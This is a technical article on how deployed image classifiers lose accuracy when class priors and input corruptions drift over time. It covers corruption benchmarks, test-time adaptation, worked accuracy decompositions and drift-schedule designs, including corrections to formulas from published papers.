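# Robustness of deployed classifiers when class priors and input corruptions drift over time

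## Drifting class priors and drifting input corruptions

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers usually train it once on labeled examples and then deploy it unchanged. Its accuracy depends on new inputs resembling the training data, and over a long deployment they resemble it less. The mix of classes changes, so a class that was rare in training becomes common. The inputs also degrade as lenses gather dirt, sensors age and the weather worsens. Machine-learning researchers call any such change a distribution shift, or drift when it happens over time.

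Both kinds of drift occur at once in pictures from wildlife cameras. Ecologists leave these camera traps, triggered by heat or motion, at fixed spots and use a classifier to name the species in each picture. Vegetation, light and weather change how an animal looks in the picture, and migration changes which animals appear. For *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected records from 546 cameras, each covering at least six months, and divided each record into intervals of roughly 30 days. To measure the change in species mix, they summed the absolute changes in every species' share from one interval to the next, then averaged the sums. The result can range from 0 (the same mix throughout) to 2 (a complete turnover each time). One camera scored 0.12. Another scored 0.77, which means that on average about 39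 percent of the mix passed from some species to others between one interval and the next.

The ecologists in that study label their pictures afterwards and can retrain on them, but many deployments have no such labels. In the online unlabeled setting, a batch of inputs arrives at each time step t, and the system must classify it before the next batch arrives. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) states the usual rule that true labels are used only to score the predictions, and any adjustment of the model must rely on its own predictions and on statistics of the current batch. The source model is the classifier as it stood at the end of training, and the source distribution is the distribution of its training data.

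### Label shift and covariate shift

Let x stand for an input and y for its class. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(y) is the class prior, the share of each class in the data, and π_t(y) denotes its value at time t. The term p(x|y) describes what inputs of a given class look like, p(x) describes the inputs as a whole, and p(y|x) is the probability of a class once the input is known. With a subscript s for the source distribution and t for the current one, the standard definitions, as Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, give them, are:

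- Label shift: p_t(y) ≠ p_s(y), while p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y).
- Covariate shift, in the strict sense: p_t(x) ≠ p_s(x), while p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x).

Label shift reduces accuracy because the best prediction for an ambiguous input depends on how common each class is. Suppose a camera's training pictures held deer and boar in equal numbers, and a certain dusk picture is twice as likely if the animal is a deer as if it is a boar. The probability of a deer is then two thirds. If boar later outnumber deer nine to one, that probability falls to (2 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or about 18 percent, but the source model still classifies the picture as a deer.

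Fog on the lens is harder to classify. In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) describe it precisely by treating an image as the output of a measuring process, X = m_E(L), where L is the underlying scene and E is the environment, including lighting and camera properties. They call a change in this process measurement shift, as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a car drives into bad weather. The scenes can stay the same, with the same animals in the same proportions, but p(x|y) certainly changes, since pictures of deer have become pictures of deer in fog.

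The strict definition requires p(y|x) to stay fixed, which is doubtful under a corruption such as fog. Fog destroys information, so a grey smudge that nearly always meant a boar in clear weather may mean a deer just as often in fog, and p(y|x) has then changed for that picture. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) suggests that the strict condition may be too restrictive ever to hold in nature, because it requires class probabilities to stay equal over the whole input space, a much stronger requirement than an unchanged boundary between classes. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) argues that the condition should hold at least approximately for its image shifts (black borders and data augmentation), because they can cut out relevant features but rarely change the true label. That argument concerns the label of each individual picture,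 but a picture can keep its label while becoming much harder to tell from pictures of another class.

Researchers who study corruption use "covariate shift" loosely, usually to mean that the inputs of each class look different while each input keeps its true label. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) states the strict definition, then applies the term to noisy and blurred photographs. Niu and colleagues do much the same. *Fed-ADE* (Park, Joe and colleagues, 2026), which concerns models that adapt across many separate devices, defines covariate shift as a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays roughly constant. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls that case "conditional shift" and keeps "covariate shift" for the strict sense, but its example of the strict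 sense is a driving model that encounters fog and snow.

The terms also overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that p(x) is the sum over classes of p(x|y) p(y), so any change in p(x) must come from the priors, the appearance of the classes, or both. For example, an operator who notices only that the images have become whiter cannot tell whether snow has changed how the classes look or white hares have become more common.

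Methods that correct for label shift assume that p(x|y) stays fixed. If it does, the source model's error rates within each class also stay fixed, so a change in how often it predicts each class must reflect a change in the priors. Corruption can change those error rates, which makes the inference invalid. For example, suppose a source model correctly identifies 90 percent of deer and 90 percent of boar at a site where the two are equally common, so it reports deer in half the pictures. Fog then reduces its accuracy on deer to 60 percent but leaves boar unaffected. Reported deer fall to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35 percent. A correction that uses the old error rates would solve 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.35 for the proportion of deer, π, and estimate that it has dropped to 31 percent, although the population has not changed. Adjusting the classifier to match that estimate would cause it to label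 even more deer as boar.

The assumption that appearance within each class, p(x|y), stays fixed is strong even where label shift seems the natural description. During COVID-19, for example, the share of positive cases changed together with treatment protocols, the age of the infected and the virus itself (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023, *RLSbench*). *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) makes a similar point about hospitals with different equipment. Garg and colleagues therefore study "relaxed label shift", in which the priors may change freely but p(x|y) may move by at most a small distance ε for any class. They concede that this bound is hard to verify from finite samples. Heavy fog or noise could also exceed a small bound. Other formal models of combined shift include factorizable joint shift, which Tasche (2026) analyzes in *Factorizable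 Joint Shift Revisited*.

### How drift unfolds over time

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines drift by two positions in the stream, a start and an end, between which the joint distribution p_t(x, y) changes. In abrupt drift, the start and end coincide, as when a technician swaps the camera. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and more and more examples come from the new one. In incremental drift, a single distribution changes continuously, without such a mixture. Many authors call both slow forms "gradual".

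If the appearance of each class is fixed, drawing a growing share of examples from a new population is the same as shifting the class priors smoothly from old to new. For corruptions, gradually mixing in examples from new conditions differs from smoothly changing the severity of the corruption. For example, a week in which half the pictures are clear and half are obscured by dense fog differs from a week of light mist, even if the average visibility is equal.

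Drift can also recur. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes recurrence as a return to an earlier state of the process that generates the data, as happens with the seasons. Drift that recurs at regular intervals is periodic. Jeon and colleagues observe that, with recurring seasons, a camera's images next month may resemble those from a much earlier month more than those from the month just past, so the most recently updated model is not always the best one to use.

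Drift in class priors is easy to confuse with temporal label correlation, in which examples of one class arrive close together. A herd of deer that lingers in front of the camera may fill an entire batch in a month when deer make up a tenth of all pictures. Shuffling that month's pictures would break up the run of deer but preserve any change in their share from one month to the next. The literature often merges the two. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of a model trained on images paired with text, examines label shift "induced by temporal correlation in the test stream". Merging them is defensible if the prior is measured batch by batch, since a run of deer is then a very fast label shift. But the two call for different handling, because a system can estimate a seasonal change over many batches, while a herd may be gone before the estimate has settled.

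### The standard corruption benchmarks

Most research on corrupted images uses test sets from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The paper's main benchmark, ImageNet-C, starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Software applies 15 types of corruption to each image at five levels of severity, which produces 75 corrupted versions of the set, or 3.75 million images.

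| Group | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, frosted windows, a camera moving quickly or toward its subject |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting and object color, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, file compression |

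Where possible, the corruption varies between images even at the same severity, so each fog cloud is different. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure performance on types of degradation that were absent from training. They supply four extra corruption types, one per group, for further experiments, and later researchers have used these to tune their methods.

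CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same kinds of corruption to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain very small images in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They are common in experiments on adaptation because they take little compute to run. To turn the benchmarks into streams, researchers usually present the 15 corruption types one after another, with abrupt changes between them. According to Maharana and colleagues, each type customarily has 10,000 images for the CIFAR sets and 5,000 for ImageNet-C, so one full pass has 150,000 images for each CIFAR set and 75,000 for ImageNet-C.

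These benchmarks vary the corruptions but not the class priors, because each corrupted version contains the same images with the same labels. Garg and colleagues, who include both CIFAR sets in their benchmark, had to resample the test images to change the priors.

### Adapting without labels

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test a fixed network, and the usual evaluation judges each image on its own. Schneider and colleagues object that this is stricter than many real situations, because a car in a hailstorm or a camera with a dirty lens meets the same corruption repeatedly and could adapt to it. Test-time adaptation tries to do this by changing a deployed model, or only its outputs, using the unlabeled inputs that arrive. Some methods reweight the predicted class probabilities and leave the network unchanged. Others update the network's parameters θ, typically by one small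 step per batch, θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α∇L(x_t; θ_t), where α is the learning rate and L is a loss that requires no labels. In the strict online form that Maharana and colleagues describe, the method processes each batch once and has no access to the original training data.

One way to build such a loss is to train the model on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were the true classes. This works to the extent that the predictions are right. Training on a wrong pseudo-label reinforces the model's mistake, and because each update starts from the previous one, errors can build up over a long stream.

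Another way to adapt a classifier is to adjust its normalization statistics. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. For each feature, the layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so that later layers receive values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A deployed network ordinarily uses means and variances computed from the training data. Noise or fog shifts the activations, so the stored statistics no longer match them, and later layers receive inputs on a different scale from those they were trained on. A method can replace the stored statistics with ones computed from the current batch, but the new statistics then depend on what the batch contains. The mean of a feature is an average over the classes present, weighted by their shares, so a batch full of deer shifts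 the statistics even when the images are uncorrupted.

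## Measuring what an unadapted model loses

An unadapted model gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so its accuracy changes only when the incoming pictures change. Let R_y(s) be the model's recall on class y at corruption severity s, meaning the fraction of that class's inputs that it labels correctly. Its accuracy at time t is

A_t = Σ_y π_t(y) R_y(s_t)

The formula is the law of total probability. Overall accuracy is the sum, over all classes, of each class's probability times the model's accuracy on that class. Label shift changes only the class probabilities, and corruption that affects all classes alike changes only the per-class accuracies.

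### A two-class example

Suppose a model has the following confusion matrices, one for clean inputs and one for corrupted ones. Each row gives the fraction of inputs from one true class that the model assigns to each of the two labels.

| True class | Clean, labeled A | Clean, labeled B | Corrupted, labeled A | Corrupted, labeled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

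On clean inputs, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88 when class A makes up 80 percent of the data, and 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.82 when it makes up 20 percent. On corrupted inputs, the corresponding accuracies are 0.55 and 0.70. The same change in prior lowers accuracy by 6 points on clean inputs but raises it by 15 points on corrupted ones, because corruption turns A from the easier class into the harder one.

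The two losses are therefore not additive. Relative to clean data with 80 percent A, the change of prior alone lowers accuracy by 6 points and corruption alone lowers it by 33. Adding these losses would predict 49 percent accuracy when both happen, but accuracy falls only to 70 percent.

A change of prior can move accuracy by at most half the summed absolute change in class shares times the gap between the highest and lowest recall, for any number of classes. In the example, half the summed change is 0.6 and the gap is 0.10 or 0.25, which gives the 6 and 15 points. For the more changeable of the two cameras described earlier, the summed change averaged 0.77 from one month to the next. If recall differed by at most 25 points across its species, changes in the species mix could move accuracy by at most about 10 points a month on average.

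Real corruptions reduce recall more for some classes than for others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) measured the recall of each class on CIFAR-10-C for ResNet56, a small image network. Gaussian noise reduced mean accuracy from 93.7 to 41.6 percent, but one class kept a far higher recall than the rest. The network was also assigning many noisy pictures of other classes to it. High recall under corruption can mean only that the model favors that class, which is a reason to record the whole confusion matrix and not only its diagonal. Cat was the most vulnerable class under adversarial perturbations, which an attacker designs to fool the network, but not under most natural corruptions.

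### Losses from an outdated decision rule

Part of the lost accuracy comes from a decision rule still based on the training priors, as with the dusk picture that might show a deer or a boar. Suppose A falls to 10 percent of the clean data in the example. The model's accuracy is then 81 percent, barely lower than at 20 percent. But the inputs it labels A now include more Bs (18 percent of all inputs) than true As (9 percent). Someone who knew the current priors would relabel all of these inputs as B, which would raise overall accuracy to 90 percent. The outdated rule therefore lowers accuracy by 9 points, although neither class's recall has changed since training.

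An engineer can separate the two losses by scoring the same labeled data twice, once with the original decision rule and once with the best rule for current conditions. The difference between the scores is the loss due to the original rule. Any remaining loss relative to clean inputs with the same class priors comes from information about the class that corruption has removed from the model's outputs.

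On the corrupted inputs with 80 percent A, the original rule scores 55 percent. The best rule that sees only the model's labels answers A every time and scores 80 percent. By this comparison, 25 of the 33 points lost to corruption come from the rule and 8 from weaker evidence. Knowing the prior would not recover those 25 points. With the clean confusion matrix, an input labeled B is still more likely to be B than A (0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 against 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08), so a correction that used the right priors and the old error rates would change nothing. Answering A every time also reduces recall on B to zero, which is useless to an ecologist who wants to count Bs, so accuracy should appear next to the recall for each class. A rule that used the model's full probabilities might do better, if corruption left them informative.

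Class priors also shift in medical imaging, because a clinic may see a disease far more or less often than the hospital that supplied the training data. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical classification tasks and found that such shifts harm calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies), make the old decision rule suboptimal, and make development scores a poor guide to performance in deployment. In one illustration, recall stays at 0.80 on one class and 0.90 on the other, but the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels, falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the class mix changes. The paper recommends first estimating the priors at the deployment site, then recalibrating the model and resetting its decision rule.

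### Mapping accuracy over priors and severities

Accuracy on held-out source data describes a single combination of prior and severity, and *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that it is a biased estimate once the new data follow a different distribution. Labeled source data are nevertheless enough to estimate the rest of the map, provided that software can imitate the expected corruptions:

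1. Set aside labeled images that played no part in training, and make a copy of them for each corruption type at each severity.
2. Run the source model once on every copy and save its predicted probabilities.
3. For each type and severity, count how often the model assigns each true class to each label. This gives the confusion matrix, with the recalls on its diagonal.
4. Choose a grid of priors, for example 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent for class A. At each grid point, multiply the recalls by the priors and add them up.
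5. Apply the best rule for each grid point to the saved probabilities, and record how much accuracy it recovers.

A regular grid of priors becomes impractical with dozens of classes, so researchers often draw priors at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates class shares that sum to one. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) centers these draws on the training priors and uses a parameter α to control the strength of the shift, from mild (α = 10) to severe (α = 0.1). It then resamples test examples to match each draw. It applies both the shifts and the corrections to saved probabilities, so the comparisons between systems are paired on the same examples. The formula gives an unadapted model's expected accuracy without resampling, but resampling is necessary for a model that adapts to its own batches, because the class mix can change its recalls.

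The number of test images per class limits the precision of per-class recall estimates. The standard error of an estimated recall R is √(R(1 − R)/n), where n is the number of test images in that class. At a recall of 0.80, the standard error is about 1.3 points with the 1,000 images per class in CIFAR-10 and 5.7 points with the 50 per class in ImageNet. A full confusion matrix for ImageNet has a million cells but only 50,000 images, so most cells are empty.

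Each corruption type needs its own matrices, because severity 3 of one type can be much harder than severity 3 of another. In *SwordBench* (2026), which tested the image-text model CLIP, accuracy began to drop visibly at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and at severity 4 for shot noise. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tried to put new sensor faults on the same scale as the standard corruptions by comparing how far each one altered 500 images, but at severity 5 the new faults were often still harsher than the standard corruptions. *SwordBench* left out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, and no adaptation method can recover what is missing from the image.

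### How much accuracy falls with severity

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks' errors on ImageNet-C with those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For each corruption type, they added up a network's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The average over the 15 types, expressed as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it also had a lower error on clean images, 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5. A second score counts only the increase in error over clean images, and ResNet-50 scored 105 on it, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. They concluded that several years of progress had made networks more accurate but hardly more robust.

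Later pretrained models have changed that. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 of them on ImageNet-C. The figures below are the percentage of its clean accuracy that a model loses on corrupted images, (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / clean accuracy. A model with 80 percent clean accuracy and a loss of 50 percent classifies 40 percent of the corrupted images correctly.

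| Model | Training images | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million | 16.4 | 26.9 | 36.9 | 50.9 | 65.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 (OpenAI) | 400 million | 12.8 | 23.1 | 32.8 | 47.0 | 62.4 |
| ViT-B-16 | 14 million | 7.1 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 33.0 | 50.1 |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 22 billion | 4.3 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 22.3 | 34.6 |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 19.0 |

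DINOv2-G loses little more at severity 5 than ResNet50 loses at severity 1. SigLIP2 was trained on about 155 times as many images as DINOv2-G but loses nearly twice as much at severity 5, so the amount of training data does not explain the ranking. Across all the models and several kinds of disturbance, Zimmerli and colleagues found that robustness rose more with model size than with dataset size, and they credit DINOv2's carefully selected training images for part of its lead. For every model in the table, the loss grows fastest at the top of the severity scale, so an average over the five severities understates the eventual loss from a lens that keeps getting dirtier.

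Clean accuracy has also become a poor guide to how much a model loses under corruption. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several large image models by training a simple classifier on top of each. On clean ImageNet images, SigLIP 2 reached 89.1 percent, DINOv3 88.4 and DINOv2 87.3. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, SigLIP 2 did worst of the three at 30.0, behind DINOv2 at 24.1 and DINOv3 at 19.6.

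Models that answer questions about pictures often tolerate noise and poor lighting well but are more vulnerable to other changes. The severity level of a corruption is a poor guide to how much accuracy these models lose, so its effect has to be measured. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, with 42 graded corruptions and seven simple changes such as flipping the image. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the picture, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest level of glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The worst single change lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), an unadapted model answered 59.3 percent of questions correctly at the lowest level of Gaussian noise, 60.9 percent at the next and 58.3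 percent at the third. Under overexposure, its accuracy rose with severity, from 56.8 to 60.5 percent.

A small loss may also mean that the model was barely using the image. Saxena and colleagues checked this by removing the images entirely. Accuracy fell by 44 to 51 points on MMBench but by only 7 to 17 on MMMU-Pro, a harder reasoning test, so image corruption has little room to lower accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

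The ImageNet-C figures all come from test sets with equal numbers of images per class, so each is an unweighted average of the per-class recalls and shows only how far accuracy falls under a uniform prior. An operator whose images are 80 percent deer needs to know the recall on deer, which can't be determined from these averages.

### An experiment that varied both shifts

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, changed class priors and noise separately on images whose true class probabilities they could calculate. They trained three normalizing flows, one each on photographs of cat, dog and wild animal faces. A normalizing flow is a generative model that can produce images and compute the exact probability density of any image. Given a chosen class prior, Bayes' rule then gives the exact p(y|x) for the distribution that the flows and prior define.

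In the experiment on shifts, Khorasani and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on sets of 5,000 generated images. Some sets had unequal class shares, some had Gaussian noise and some had both. They measured the change in priors as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y) / (1/3)), in nats. They tested every model on the same 2,000 clean images from the baseline distribution and averaged each result over three runs.

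| Training data | Divergence of priors (nats) | Test accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no noise | about 0 | 97.67 | – |
| Shares 50/30/20 | 0.070 | 97.45 | −0.22 |
| Shares 70/20/10 | 0.293 | 97.38 | −0.28 |
| Noise 0.05 | about 0 | 97.58 | −0.08 |
| Noise 0.10 | about 0 | 95.70 | −1.97 |
| Noise 0.15 | about 0 | 76.92 | −20.75 |
| Shares 50/30/20, noise 0.05 | 0.070 | 97.03 | −0.63 |
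| Shares 70/20/10, noise 0.10 | 0.293 | 95.65 | −2.02 |

The paper concludes that the type of shift matters more than its size, because noise caused collapse at a divergence comparable to that of harmless changes in priors. However, its appendix shows that the reported divergence covers only class shares, so it is close to zero for every balanced set, however noisy the images are. The experiment shows that these levels of noise did more damage than these changes in priors, but it provides no common scale for comparing the sizes of the two shifts.

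The direction of the shift matters even more for anyone planning a deployment. These models were trained on noisy images and tested on clean ones, the reverse of a deployed model, which is trained on clean data and then receives noisy inputs. The models trained with noise of 0.15 scored 98 percent on held-out images with the same noise but failed on clean ones. The same failure might occur if an engineer trained a model at a site with a poor camera and moved it to a site with a good one.

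The size of that failure may not be typical either. The three runs at 0.15 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The noise was also weak. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so 0.15 corresponds to 0.075 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, just below the 0.08 that *ConwayNet* (2026) gives for severity 1 of the benchmark's Gaussian noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) trained ResNet-50 on real photographs with noise of about 0.5 and found that it became more robust, even to blur and weather effects that contain no such noise, which would be unlikely if the network could classify only noisy pictures.

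The result for priors generalizes better, at least to tasks this easy. The model trained on balanced, clean data misclassified 2.33 percent of a balanced test set. Even if all those errors fell in one class, the model's recall on that class would be about 93 percent, and raising the class to 70 percent of the data would lower accuracy by at most about 2.6 points. The best possible classifier for these images is right 99.77 percent of the time, so few images are ambiguous enough for the prior to affect the prediction. More camera-trap pictures taken at dusk or in fog may be ambiguous, and the same change in class shares could lower accuracy on them far more.

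## Building a test stream with a drift schedule

A map of accuracy over class priors and corruption severities is enough to describe how well an unadapted model performs, but the accuracy of an adapting model also depends on the order in which conditions arrive. For example, a model that has adapted to a month of fog may do badly on the first clear day. To test an adaptation method, researchers therefore arrange labeled images into a stream whose drift schedule sets the class priors, the corruption or both at each time step.

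### Four schedules for class priors

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, built their streams by mixing two fixed sets of class shares:

π_t = (1 − α_t) · μ_start + α_t · μ_end

The schedule is the rule that sets the weight α_t, which lies between 0 and 1. In the experiments on standard datasets, μ_start gives every class equal probability and μ_end gives one class probability 1. At each step, the experimenter draws labels from π_t and then picks a random image from each label's class, so label shift is the only shift in the stream.

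The prior variation V_T measures how far the class shares travel over T steps:

V_T = Σ_(t=2..T) Σ_y |π_t(y) − π_(t−1)(y)|

For a mixture of two fixed sets of shares, this is the distance between the two sets multiplied by the total movement of α_t. With ten classes, a full switch from equal shares to a single class raises one share from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the other nine from 0.1 to 0, so the distance is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. The table gives results for T = 10,000 steps, which Bai and colleagues also used. They set the period L in proportion to √T, and the table uses L = √T = 100 steps.

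| Schedule | Rule for α_t | V_T | Largest change in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | t/T | 1.8 | 0.00018 |
| Square | switches between 0 and 1 every L/2 steps | about 360 | 1.8 |
| Sine | sin(πi/L), where i = t mod L | about 360 | 0.057 |
| Bernoulli | switches between 0 and 1 with a 1 percent chance at each step | about 180 | 1.8 |

Under the linear schedule, α_t rises from 0 to 1 once. The square schedule makes 199 full switches, one every 50 steps. The sine schedule rises to 1 and returns to 0 in each period of 100 steps, so the changes in α_t add up to 200 over 100 periods. The Bernoulli schedule makes about 100 switches, but the number is random, so V_T varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 18.

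The linear schedule tests whether a method can follow slow drift without overreacting to random variation between batches. The square schedule tests how fast it recovers from an abrupt change, and whether it benefits when conditions recur at regular intervals. Under the sine schedule, the priors move as far in total as under the square schedule, but they move at every step, so any estimate from past batches is slightly out of date. Bernoulli switches are abrupt and irregular. The average wait between them is 100 steps, but about one wait in ten lasts ten steps or fewer. An experimenter can raise the chance of a switch to 2 percent per step to compare regular and irregular switching at the same V_T.

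V_T has to be calculated from the schedule, not from the labels in the stream. Ten images drawn from ten equally common classes rarely include exactly one of each. The summed absolute difference in class shares between two such batches averages about 1.0 even if the priors never change. Over 10,000 steps, these differences would add up to an apparent variation of about 10,000, far more than any schedule in the table produces.

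The sine schedule also has a higher average α_t than the other three, 2/π (0.64) rather than 0.5 (the Bernoulli schedule averages 0.5 only approximately). An unadapted model's accuracy is the sum of its recalls weighted by the class shares, so its average over a stream depends only on the average class shares. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the unadapted model's error on CIFAR-10 was 20.8 percent under the linear, square and Bernoulli schedules but 21.4 percent under the sine schedule. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, its error was 14.1 to 14.2 percent under the first three and 13.6 percent under the sine. These differences don't come from the speed or smoothness of the drift, so a method's errors on two schedules are comparable only after subtracting the unadapted model's error on each. The schedule α_t = (1 − cos(2πt/L))/2 is also smooth and has the same V_T as the sine schedule,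 but it averages 0.5.

### Choosing realistic endpoints and speeds

A stream that ends in a single class makes label shift unusually rewarding to correct. When α_t is 1, a program that ignores the images and always names that class is right every time. Experiments on CIFAR-10 from 2021 used gentler endpoints. One mix was 55 percent dogs and the other 55 percent cats, with 5 percent for every other class, so a full switch has a distance of 1.0. The streams had 100,000 steps of one image each and followed one of four schedules:

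- A constant schedule kept one mix throughout. It differed from the training mix, so there was a shift to correct but no drift.
- A monotone schedule moved steadily from one mix to the other, as the linear schedule does.
- A periodic schedule alternated between the mixes with a period of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. If each mix lasts for one period, V_T is about 1,000, 100 or 10.
- An exponential schedule also alternated, but each mix lasted two or five times as long as the one before, which gives 16 or 7 switches.

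Varying the period matters because many methods average their estimates over a fixed window of past steps, and a single period can happen to favor or penalize a particular window length. The exponential schedule covers short and long waits between switches in one run. However, when the waits double, half the switches come in the first 256 steps, so the average error over 100,000 steps mostly reflects the long waits.

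Records from real deployments can help set the speed of drift. If each step is an hour, 10,000 steps cover about 14 months. At the average monthly rates of the two cameras from Jeon and colleagues' study, the changes in species mix over that time would total about 1.7 for the first camera and 11 for the second, excluding any that reversed within a month. The linear schedule's total change is therefore close to the first camera's, but the totals for the square and sine schedules are more than 30 times the second camera's. About six full switches in 10,000 steps would match the second camera.

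Bai and colleagues also tested on 77,000 real readings from mobile-phone sensors, presented in the order they were collected. The task was to recognize whether the phone's owner was still, walking, running, cycling or traveling by car or bus. They varied the intensity of the drift by sampling the readings at different frequencies. For example, keeping only every tenth reading fits the same changes of activity into a tenth of the steps.

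### Applying the schedules to corruption severity

Park and colleagues used the same four schedules to study federated learning, in which many devices adapt their own models and share some of the updated parameters but not their data. They simulated 100 devices over 100 time steps. For label shift, they moved each device's priors between equal shares and the device's own target, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.1. With ten classes, the distance between equal shares and such a target averages about 1.4.

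Each device kept one type of corruption, such as Gaussian noise or blur, while the severity followed the schedule. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C have 19 types, including the four extra ones, so several devices must have shared each type. This design isolates changes in severity because no device has to adjust to a new type of corruption.

The mixture formula does not carry over directly to severity, because an equal mix of clean and heavily corrupted images is not the same as moderate corruption throughout. Park and colleagues describe the severity itself as changing but do not state how a weight translates into one of the five severity levels. A simple choice is to multiply the weight by 5 and round, with 0 standing for clean images. Over 100 steps of the linear schedule, this gives about 10 steps of clean images, 20 at each of severities 1 to 4, and 10 at severity 5. Under the square and Bernoulli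 schedules, the stream jumps between clean images and severity 5 without using the levels in between.

Accuracy usually falls fastest at the top of the severity scale, so a linear rise in severity would make accuracy decline at an increasing rate. For a steady decline, an experimenter can use the accuracy map to choose, for each step, the severity at which the source model has the intended accuracy.

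### Two errors in the published formulas

Two of the formulas for these schedules need correcting if copied from the papers. Bai and colleagues write that the Bernoulli schedule keeps α_t at its previous value with probability 1/√T and otherwise flips it to 1 − α_(t−1). With 10,000 steps, the chance of keeping the value is only 1 percent, which gives about 9,900 switches and a V_T of about 17,800. V_T would then grow in proportion to T, but they state in the same passage that it grows in proportion to √T, which is true only if 1/√T is the probability of a switch, as in the table above.

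Streams that switch rarely and streams that switch at almost every step test nearly opposite abilities. When switches are rare, a method gains by detecting each change and adapting to it. When they happen at almost every step, the latest batch is a misleading guide to the next, but the average over even a few steps hardly changes, so the best simple strategy is to ignore the drift and correct for the average.

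The results suggest that Bai and colleagues ran the version with rare switches. On synthetic data under this schedule, their tracking method ATLAS, which learns only from earlier steps, had an error of 4.0 percent, compared with 6.6 percent when correcting for the average of all past estimates. That gain would be very hard to explain if nearly every step reversed the one before.

Park and colleagues repeat the rule as printed. With 100 steps, the rule gives a device a 10 percent chance of keeping its value at each step, so the device would switch about 89 times instead of the intended 10 or so.

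The sine formula from Park and colleagues has a different problem. It produces negative weights, although they require the weight to lie between 0 and 1. The weight is sin(πt/√T), which for 100 steps is positive for the first 10 steps and negative for the next 10. At step 15 it equals −1, which in a mixture of equal shares and a single class would give that class a share of −0.8 and each of the other nine a share of 0.2. Bai and colleagues avoid this by restarting the count after each period, which is the same as taking the absolute value of the sine. Setting negative weights to zero would also produce valid shares, but it would hold the stream at its starting mix for half of the time.

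A few lines of code can catch both errors before an experiment begins. They should check that every class share lies between 0 and 1, that the shares add up to 1 at each step, and that the number of switches and V_T match the values worked out by hand.

### Sequences of corruption types

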